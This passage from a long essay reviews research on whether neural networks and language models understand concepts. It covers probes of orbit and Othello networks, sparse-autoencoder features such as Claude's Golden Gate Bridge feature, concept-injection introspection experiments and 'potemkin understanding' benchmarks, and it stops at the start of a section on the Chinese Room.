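The test may also have been unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could not have learned from the orbit. A planet's own mass makes almost no difference to its path around a much heavier sun, for much the same reason that light and heavy objects fall at the same rate. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two examples of the true force from each test system in the retraining data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses noticeably affect the motion,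 and its implied law was no better. So the lack of information about mass may explain some of the failure but not all of it.

They also tested three language models from 2025, giving each the true force at 10 of the 450 points in an orbit without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test was small and newer models have long since overtaken these three, so the result is weak evidence about current language models.

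### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the design of the orbit network. Dividing space into 7,000 bins had discarded the information that neighbouring bins are close together, so the network had to relearn this from the data, and it did so only roughly. When they read the coordinates back from the vectors for the bins, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances poorly is unlikely to represent a force that depends on distance.

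Using fewer bins helped, as did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But with ordinary numbers, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with small errors in them.

The most interesting change was to how much of the past the network could see. In Newton's theory, two successive positions are enough to work out the next one when the time step Δt is short:

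next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun pulls it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

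Liu and colleagues trained networks that took different numbers of past positions as input, then used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that define the ellipse. A score of 1 means the probe recovers a quantity perfectly.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

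A network given two positions of a planet represents the force, as Newton did, while one given a hundred represents the ellipse, as Kepler did. The second predicts better because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Anyone who judged the two networks by their predictions would therefore choose the one that doesn't represent the force.

This shows that an ordinary transformer can come to represent gravitational force, but it doesn't fully answer the earlier failure. The new orbits were simpler, with one planet at a time and a sun whose pull was the same in every system. The evidence also comes from probes, which show that the force can be read from the network's internal representations but not that the network would rely on it in a new task. And the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's theory, so although they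 never told the network the law, they ruled out the main alternative to it.

Freeborn's example about Mars raises the same issue. He compares two systems that learn from a small set of the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. The simpler system fits one curve to the planet's longitude over time and another to its latitude. It captures real regularities, including the loops that Mars appears to make in the sky, but contains nothing about an orbit in space. The other system assumes that Mars travels around the sun on an ellipse, and learns only which ellipse. It finds a period of 687 days and an eccentricity, or degree of flattening, of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

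Freeborn thinks the second system understands more, because it derives what we see in the sky from a simple arrangement in space. He grants that much of the credit may belong to whoever built in the ellipse, but points out that Kepler didn't search through every possible curve either. He leaves open whether a more powerful network could manage without being given the ellipse. The network that saw a hundred positions suggests that it could, since nobody had given it the ellipse. But its data came from clean simulated orbits seen from above, which are easier to work with than Brahe's observations of Mars from a moving Earth.

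### How far a representation reaches

The difference between the Othello network and the orbit network has more to do with what each had to predict than with one having a world model and the other having none. Whether an Othello move is legal depends on the board, so a network that predicts legal moves well needs to represent at least most of it. A planet's next position can be predicted from the shape of its orbit, so a network that represents that shape gains nothing from also representing the force.

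Even the Othello network's representation of the board has limits. Vafa and colleagues ran their test on Othello too. They gave each board a random label and checked whether a retrained transformer gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. The transformer was worst at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. They consider this an advantage, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. Grouping Othello boards this way is also harmless for choosing a legal move, but it can hurt performance on tasks where those boards need different answers.

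The test may also make the Othello network look worse than it is. A copy of the transformer that had not been trained on Othello was better at distinguishing boards, scoring 0.84 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Yet when both were trained to identify which colour had more discs, the Othello network was right 96 per cent of the time and the copy 75 per cent. Learning to predict moves had evidently helped the network with other questions about the board.

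A network can therefore rely on an accurate representation for every prediction without that representation being the one that explains the subject. One example is the ellipse, which is a real and compact pattern. The network that found it understands something about orbits, so Liu and colleagues are a little harsh in calling the network a curve-fitter. But an ellipse can't predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round, while someone who knows the force can add the engine's push and calculate the new path. Newton's account gives greater understanding because it covers Kepler's cases and many others, even if the network with the ellipse makes better predictions in the cases they share.

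We do not yet know whether this holds for the two networks, as it does for the two theories. Liu and colleagues expect the network that represents forces to perform better in situations unlike those it was trained on, but they have not tested this. One could add a second sun, or give the planet a brief push, and see which network needs less retraining to predict the planet's path.

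## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in a language model

Researchers studying an Othello network know what it should represent, so they can train a probe for each square of the board. They can't list all the concepts a language model might represent, because it learns from text on almost every subject. Sparse autoencoders help by extracting candidate features without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. In 2024, Anthropic used them to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers fixed this feature at an extreme value, the model claimed to be the bridge. Manipulating the representation had a striking effect on the model's output, but the resulting claim was false, which makes it odd evidence that the model understands the concept.

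### Splitting activations into features

A layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, but the model has to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores concepts as slightly overlapping directions in the space of neuron activations, which works because only a few concepts matter at a time. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so its activity alone is hard to interpret.

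To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild a layer's activations x from a long list of directions d:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant and each f is the activation of one feature, which can't be negative. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

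Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (−1, 1.74) are twice the second direction. But the three directions add up to zero, so 1 of the first, 3 of the second and 1 of the third would give the same activations. The penalty favours the first description because its feature activations total 2 instead of 5, so the autoencoder uses a single feature to describe the activity of both neurons.

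Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. The unexplained variation may include information the model uses. About 65 per cent of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

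In a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder, 82 per cent had a correlation of 0.3 or less with every neuron in earlier layers, so most of these features don't simply duplicate a single neuron. But autoencoders also find readable features in untrained networks, so a readable feature needs further tests.

### What turns the feature on

A feature for the bridge should be sensitive, responding whenever the text is about the bridge, and specific, responding only then. To check sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in every language tested. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. These spot checks are encouraging, but the researchers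 could not measure sensitivity systematically because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept.

To test how specific the feature was to the bridge, researchers had a larger Claude model rate about 1,000 examples of text that had activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. Nearly all the strongest activations came from references to the bridge. Weaker ones also came from references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active, so naming the feature after its strongest examples creates a false sense of security.

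Templeton and colleagues point out that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is a fair but partial answer. A person reading about Alcatraz may also think of the bridge, which is a mistake only if she then treats Alcatraz as a bridge. Similarly, whether a weak activation is an error depends on how the later layers use it, which no list of examples can show.

### "I am the Golden Gate Bridge"

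The researchers tested what a feature does by clamping it, replacing its activation with a fixed value while the model processed a prompt. The strengths below are multiples of the feature's normal maximum activation.

| Feature | Strength | Normal answer | Answer with the feature clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | It is an AI with no physical form | It is the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 | No error in a correct program | An invented error message |
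| Errors in code | −5 | An error message for a faulty program | The result the program would give without the fault |
| Addition | 5 | A program that multiplies 1 by 2 gives 2 | It gives 3, because it returns the sum |

When Anthropic turned up the bridge feature, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. The company let the public chat with this version for a while. When asked about its physical form, the model described itself as having the bridge's orange colour, towers and suspension cables.

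A person who sincerely said this would be confused about something, though probably not about what the bridge looks like. The description fits only the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the later layers treat this direction as being about that bridge. The researchers caused the misapplication by forcing the feature to ten times the highest value it reaches by itself, in a conversation where it would normally have been inactive. Similarly, if a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and the patient smells burnt toast, we don't conclude that he is normally unable to recognize burnt toast.

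Beckmann and Queloz count the error in favor of the view that the model has a concept, because a concept can be misapplied only if there is also a correct way to apply it. Following the philosophers Mollo and Millière, they argue that training keeps the internal states that help the model predict text, so one can say that this feature has the function of representing the bridge and that activating it for anything else is a mistake. The feature would then meet the requirement that a representation can be wrong, at least for people who accept that training can give a state a function.

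The addition feature is less famous than the Golden Gate Bridge feature but is better evidence of understanding. It responds to the names of functions in a program that add numbers. It also responds to a function that only calls another function that adds, but not if the second function multiplies. When the model works out the result of a program that adds, this feature is among the ten with the largest estimated contribution. Clamping it changed the model's answer and its explanation, which agreed with each other.

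### What a causal role requires

Beckmann and Queloz report that Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026) argue that a feature must meet two conditions to represent something, X. It must play a causal role in the mechanisms that produce the model's robust behaviour concerning X, and the model must use it in a way that explains the model's success at tasks.

Beckmann and Queloz think the steering experiment shows that the model actively exploits the bridge feature. To me, the experiment seems to show less.

 

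The model's claim to be a bridge isn't a success, so the experiment can't explain how the model succeeds. A better test would be to suppress the feature and check whether the model then gets questions about the bridge wrong while still answering others correctly, much as in Harding's test for use. Another would be to replace one concept with another at ordinary strength and check whether the model gives the answers that suit the new concept.

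Researchers at Anthropic published experiments of the second kind in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the model's activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. To replace France with China, the researchers measured how far the activations extended along each country's direction and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The same swap changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent.

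This worked even when the word for the concept did not appear anywhere. With a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. Swapping it for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, a randomly chosen swap produced the appropriate new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

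Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model had stored the country separately for the capital, the language and the continent, a single edit could not have changed all three together. This counts against a look-up table and in favour of a shared representation that the model uses to succeed, which is much closer to what Yetman and Williams ask for. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

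### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz place a feature like the one for the bridge at the lowest of three tiers of understanding. Each tier adds a new kind of connection.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The model has to treat the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark", a Greek sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it as being about the same bridge. This resembles what a concept does for a person. This kind of understanding already includes links that define the concept, such as the link between cats and mammals.

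State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts that could have been otherwise. Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised picture of how a layer might do this. Its weights turn the direction for the bridge into a sum of others:

bridge → 0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

Later layers can then use whichever fact is needed to answer the question. These links stay fixed after training, whereas the Othello network's representation of the board changes with every move, so they count that representation as a dynamic version of the same tier.

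Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Their main example is the network that adds by rotating around a circle. They note that such a rule does not change after training. Working out a new rule on the spot, from a few examples of an unfamiliar puzzle, is a separate ability.

They also caution that the higher mechanisms run alongside much shallower ones. Suppose a model has to complete "Michael" with "Jordan". It may have linked features for the man and his sport, but it may also use a circuit called an induction head, and either can produce "Jordan". The induction head works in two steps. One component marks each word in the text with the word before it, so the first "Jordan" is marked "after Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a second component finds the word with that mark and copies it. The circuit would do the same for a pair of nonsense words.

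The tiers only sort mechanisms by kind, which isn't enough for a graded account of understanding. A model with three facts about the bridge is on the same tier as a model with three thousand. The small addition network reaches the top tier, but only for addition. Anyone who assigns a model to a tier should therefore also report how reliably the model uses that tier's mechanism when a cruder one is available.

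Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, holds a simpler view. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he argued that language models turn words into features, let the features interact, and predict the next word from the result. He said that understanding consists of these features and their interactions, in people as well as machines. This view is broader than that of Beckmann and Queloz, who count only some mechanisms as understanding. The induction head also works through interacting features, and few people would call copying a nonsense word understanding. Hinton's view probably needs a condition on how well the features fit what the text is about.

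### Concepts arranged in circles

Most of these experiments assume that a concept is a direction. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent many concepts as directions. The strong form is that they represent everything this way, so a complete list of directions and their strengths would describe everything a layer represents. The success of steering supports the weak form, but the strong form is in doubt.

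Earlier experiments showed that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Beckmann and Queloz describe a further case from 2025 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To determine when to start a new line, the model compares the number of characters so far with the length of the line by rotating one representation relative to the other.

If a model represents concepts as points on a circle, manipulating them can require rotation instead of addition. For example, a model might place the seasons around a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The step from winter to spring is (−1, 1). Adding the same step to summer gives (−2, 1), which is off the circle and still closer to summer than to any other season. No fixed vector moves every season to the next one, but a quarter turn, which replaces (x, y) with (−y, x), does.

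Moving along a direction still works for attributes like smiling, but "manipulating a representation" has to include rotating it and perhaps other movements. Wilkenfeld's definition allows this because it requires only a small modification that yields another representation of the same object. Beckmann and Queloz's reading of the linear hypothesis also allows it, since a concept's strength must grow along a line but a change of angle may change the meaning.

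A sparse autoencoder can describe the circle with one direction for each season, but its list of features doesn't show that autumn comes between summer and winter. The poor results for numbers in the 2026 exchanges may have a similar cause. The researchers suggest that the model's working representation of small numbers may not line up with the directions for the number words, although the model may instead do such arithmetic elsewhere.

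### Noticing an injected concept

In all these experiments the researchers change the activations, whereas in Wilkenfeld's definition the thinker does it. One way to test whether a language model has any access of its own to its representations is to alter them and see whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes in detail experiments that did this with several Claude models and were first published in 2025.

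Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed something, did so before using the word, and identified the concept. The order matters because a model that had already started talking about dust could infer the injection from its own words.

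At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injected vectors might simply make the model say yes more often, so Lindsey also tried them with unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and the answers didn't change. The detection rate was still 18 per cent when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, which makes it less likely that the model claimed to detect a thought only as a way to mention dust.

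The model usually failed these trials. After one injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections produced confused or garbled text. Even in successful trials, the model may have invented its remarks about how the thought felt. Lindsey claims only that the model's detection and naming of the concept are grounded in its activations.

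*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) counts at least five groups that took up the question within months. They largely confirm that models can detect injections, but disagree about how to interpret this. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something was wrong but not what it was. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

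*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a likely reason in Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Some features respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one.

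Models may also detect more than their answers indicate. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model usually answered that there had been no injection, although its internal states showed clear signs of one. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

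Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer the most damaging criticism. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same occasions, so his success rates don't show which of the two the model detects. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that reports tampering whenever the activations grow too large could do as well, without monitoring anything as a thought. They could not run the test on Lindsey's own model, so it may do better, but he didn't show that it would.

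The criticism weakens the case for self-awareness more than the case for understanding. On Wilkenfeld's account, a person who understands an engine must be able to modify her representation of it, but she doesn't have to notice when somebody else modifies it.

### Holding a concept in mind

A second experiment by Lindsey bears on the definition more directly. He asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. In every model he tested, the match was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to. In most models, the match was above the level for unrelated words even when they were told not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the extra activity faded by the last layer, so the model represented the concept internally without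 it appearing in the text.

When a model is asked to think about a concept, its representation of that concept might strengthen only because the word appears in the prompt. Lindsey found smaller differences or none when the prompt merely contained statements such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". But the 2026 study from Anthropic found that mentioning a concept could sometimes strengthen its representation almost as much as an instruction to think about it, so the models' control is weaker than the aquarium result suggests.

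Mental arithmetic is harder to dismiss as repetition of the input. The same study asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in the later layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the copied sentence. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order, and interventions confirmed that the model was using these values at those depths. The model changes a representation step by step and gets a correct result without a researcher supplying a vector. A calculator can do this too, but the same model can also work out how many legs an unnamed animal has and identify a country's capital.

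To test how much the model depends on these directions, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to produce. Anthropic reports that the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

The same division appears within a single subject, the language of a Spanish passage. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French", the model said the passage was in French and changed its example of a famous author who wrote in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently registers the language in more than one way, and the replacement affects only one of them. Testing only whether the model could continue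 the passage would therefore reveal very little about whether it could use the fact that the passage is in Spanish for anything else.

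## Concepts that language models define but fail to apply

A language model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. OpenAI's GPT-4o could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

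### Why a few questions are enough for people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject, yet we trust it to show whether a student understands. Mancoridis and colleagues think exams work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. For example, a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5, 8 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the middle line would expose the mistake.

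To make this exact, they consider all the texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f gives each text x a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

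A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have the right interpretation, but this guarantee covers only the misunderstandings in F. A program might define a haiku correctly and then count silent e's as syllables whenever it writes one. People who design exams for other people will not test for that mistake if no person ever makes it.

The argument is a good reason not to read a model's exam results as we would a student's. But its definition of understanding is too strict. A single wrong verdict makes f differ from f\*, so by this definition a poet who miscounts the syllables once does not understand haiku. The definition also allows only one verdict per text, whereas GPT-4o used "soft" as a rhyme when writing and rejected it when judging. The experiments are more informative because they measure how often models go wrong.

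### Defining, recognising, making and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The error rates below count only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

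| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | About 27 per cent |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 40 per cent |
| Edit | Change a game so that it becomes, or stops being, zero-sum | 40 per cent |

The editing task is the closest of the three to Wilkenfeld's definition, because it requires a small change with a particular result. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so payoffs of 3 and −3 fit but 3 and −2 don't. To edit a game correctly, a model has to work out what the altered game would be. In other edits, it had to restore the missing part of a poem, or add a line of dialogue to a Reddit post to show that the writer did or didn't have some bias. Success at such tasks is part of understanding on ability-based accounts, while on the manipulability definition it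 is evidence that the model can manipulate an internal representation.

The models got 60 per cent of the edits right, so they could often manipulate these concepts, but not reliably. That figure mostly reflects their performance on game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all of the psychology edits right, but 69 per cent of the game theory edits.

In a separate test of self-contradiction, each model produced five examples and five non-examples of every concept, and later judged them without being told that it had written them. The judgements of the nine models in this test contradicted their original answers about 11 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers.

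Another test had models write new exam questions, answer them and grade the answers. In one case, a Claude model asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong. The models' grades conflicted with their own answers about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test does not count cases where a model marks its own wrong answer as right. But some of these conflicts may be slips in working out an answer, which people also make with concepts they understand.

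### Scores without a human comparison

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study doubled some of its error rates. The study reports the classification rate as 0.55 because guessing would get half the answers wrong and the researchers wanted guessing to score 1. They state this openly, and correcting for guessing is normal, but a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models got most answers wrong. The post also wrongly halves the 40 per cent error rates for generating and editing, which the study had not doubled.

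Its objection that nobody gave the tasks to people is more serious. Students memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, although they picked the examples for that purpose. They also simulated a stricter exam that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that passing it predicted later success only slightly better than a correct definition alone. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got all ten further questions right. Someone with an independent 95 per cent chance on each question would do that only 60 per cent of the time.

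Some of the tasks are hard for people too. One asked for a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose at random and neither could do better by changing the probabilities. The model had to design the game so that one player took her first action with a given probability, say 0.3. The definition doesn't tell you how. The trick is that her probabilities must leave the *other* player indifferent between his two actions. Suppose his first action pays him 7 when she takes her first action and nothing otherwise, while his second pays him 3 when she takes her second and nothing otherwise. His average payoffs are then equal:

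0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

Many economics students could recite the definition of a game theory concept and still fail to design a game that meets set requirements. Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory generation task but got only 18 per cent of the game theory classifications wrong, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in designing games to order.

Poetry poses a different problem, because syllables and rhymes are probably harder for language models, which receive text in chunks instead of letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that this is why they have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A person who had learned English only from books might think that "cough" rhymes with "bough" and still understand what a rhyme is. But this doesn't account for GPT-4o's use of "soft", because the model recognized the mistake when asked.

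People, too, can judge better than they produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this gap in language models to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory. We often recognise a name we couldn't recall. GPT-4o's poem seems odd because a person who noticed the bad rhyme would go back and change it, but GPT-4o was writing word by word and couldn't. Models that draft their reasoning first have a chance to check. This seems to make them more consistent, but not better at everything. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than V3, which doesn't reason first, but got 52 per cent of its edits wrong, compared with V3's 36 per cent.

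### Missing, partial or unused

The failures could mean that the models don't understand these concepts at all, understand them partly, or understand them but don't always apply that understanding. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, because a model with no grasp of rhyme couldn't tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, and guessing would rarely produce a correct edit to a game.

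Queloz and Beckmann argue that the third possibility remains open. Several mechanisms contribute to each word a model writes, so the same bad rhyme could have four causes. The model may have no mechanism for finding rhymes at that point, the mechanism may stay inactive, the model may apply it to the wrong word, or cruder mechanisms may outweigh it even when it is applied correctly. They therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its hold, which is how reliably those mechanisms control what the model does.

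In a 2025 study by Rai and colleagues, language models made mistakes at balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. A behavioural test would have suggested that the models did not understand how brackets work. Nobody has traced GPT-4o's rhyme in this way, so unused understanding is only a possible explanation for the potemkin results. Even if that explanation is correct, a reliable mechanism does not help someone using the model when unreliable ones outweigh it.

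*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance both to question good results and to explain bad ones. For example, a competent student can fail an exam because they panic. Researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction only to question good results.

The view that models partly understand concepts needs fewer assumptions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the models' understanding in use as real but uneven and tied to the statistics of their training data, and notes that accuracy drops sharply on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. Keyon Vafa, who worked on both the potemkin study and the orbit experiment, told the Harvard Gazette in *Does AI understand?* that a model can correctly say how to stack a marble, a beach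 ball, a stove pot and some grass, but he thinks models rely on countless memorised rules that often turn out to be incoherent. Such rules would explain the uneven results well, but so would a sound mechanism that only weakly influences the model's output, and more questions of the same kind won't distinguish the two explanations.

An earlier attempt combined behaviour with a look inside. In 2022, Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for having a concept into four tests for image models. They invented 18 words, such as "dax" and "blick", each for a different combination of layout, shape and edge. The tests ask whether:

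- changing one of these features in the picture changes the word as it should;
- a probe finds the same feature wherever it occurs;
- deleting one feature from the activations leaves the others intact;
- deleting a feature that the word depends on ruins the model's choice of word.

The models did well on the first three tests, but the evidence on the fourth was unclear, partly because the method deleted only information that a linear probe could detect. Only the first test is purely behavioural, and it is the one Lovering and Pavlick also gave to people. The most common human answer was right only 63 per cent of the time, mainly because fuzzy edges are hard to see, and they didn't conclude from this that people lack the concept of a fuzzy edge.

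### Newer models

Language models have become better at applying concepts since 2025, in some cases much better, but they still sometimes fail. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin tasks on later models, so the evidence comes from similar tests.

The clearest improvement is on puzzles with coloured grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 of them, based on 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle gives a model three grids before and after a change, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to ten new grids. Qwen3-32B got 10.5 per cent of the new grids right. Qwen3.5-27B, a later and slightly smaller model, got 63.5 per cent. It did best on finding centres, at 83 per cent, and worst on counting, at 33 per cent. Every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. This is a strict standard,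 since a model with an independent 87 per cent chance on each grid would meet it only a quarter of the time. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the strongest models might do considerably better.

Progress on self-contradiction is harder to judge. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.89 for agreement with their own examples and 0.67 for agreement with their own non-examples. The average, 0.78, is the same as the 2025 test's result on this scale. But GPT-4o, which did worst in 2025, came close to perfect on several of the new tests, so the new tests are probably easier and the matching averages don't rule out improvement.

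One of the new tests was still very hard. The model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31. The mistake could be in the rewriting or the answering, but either way the model failed to carry through its own change.

But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. They compared only ten models, and within any one model, consistency about a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. Still, consistency and mistakes could go together. A person who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will write them that way and then judge them correct.

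Language models can have trouble judging definitions, even though stating them was the easy part in 2025. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with versions that had subtle errors added. Most of the models caught the altered versions but also rejected many of the originals. Opus 4.6, by contrast, tended to identify a problem but accept the definition anyway. Some of the rejections may be fair. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and an expert could object that other kinds of model have hyperparameters too.

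## The Chinese Room: manipulation without meaning or experience

Some critics think that skill with symbols, however great, never amounts to knowing what they mean, even in a language model that applied every concept correctly. The best-known argument for this view is in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most readers will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it had general information about restaurants. Some people concluded that it literally understood the story.

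### The man in the room

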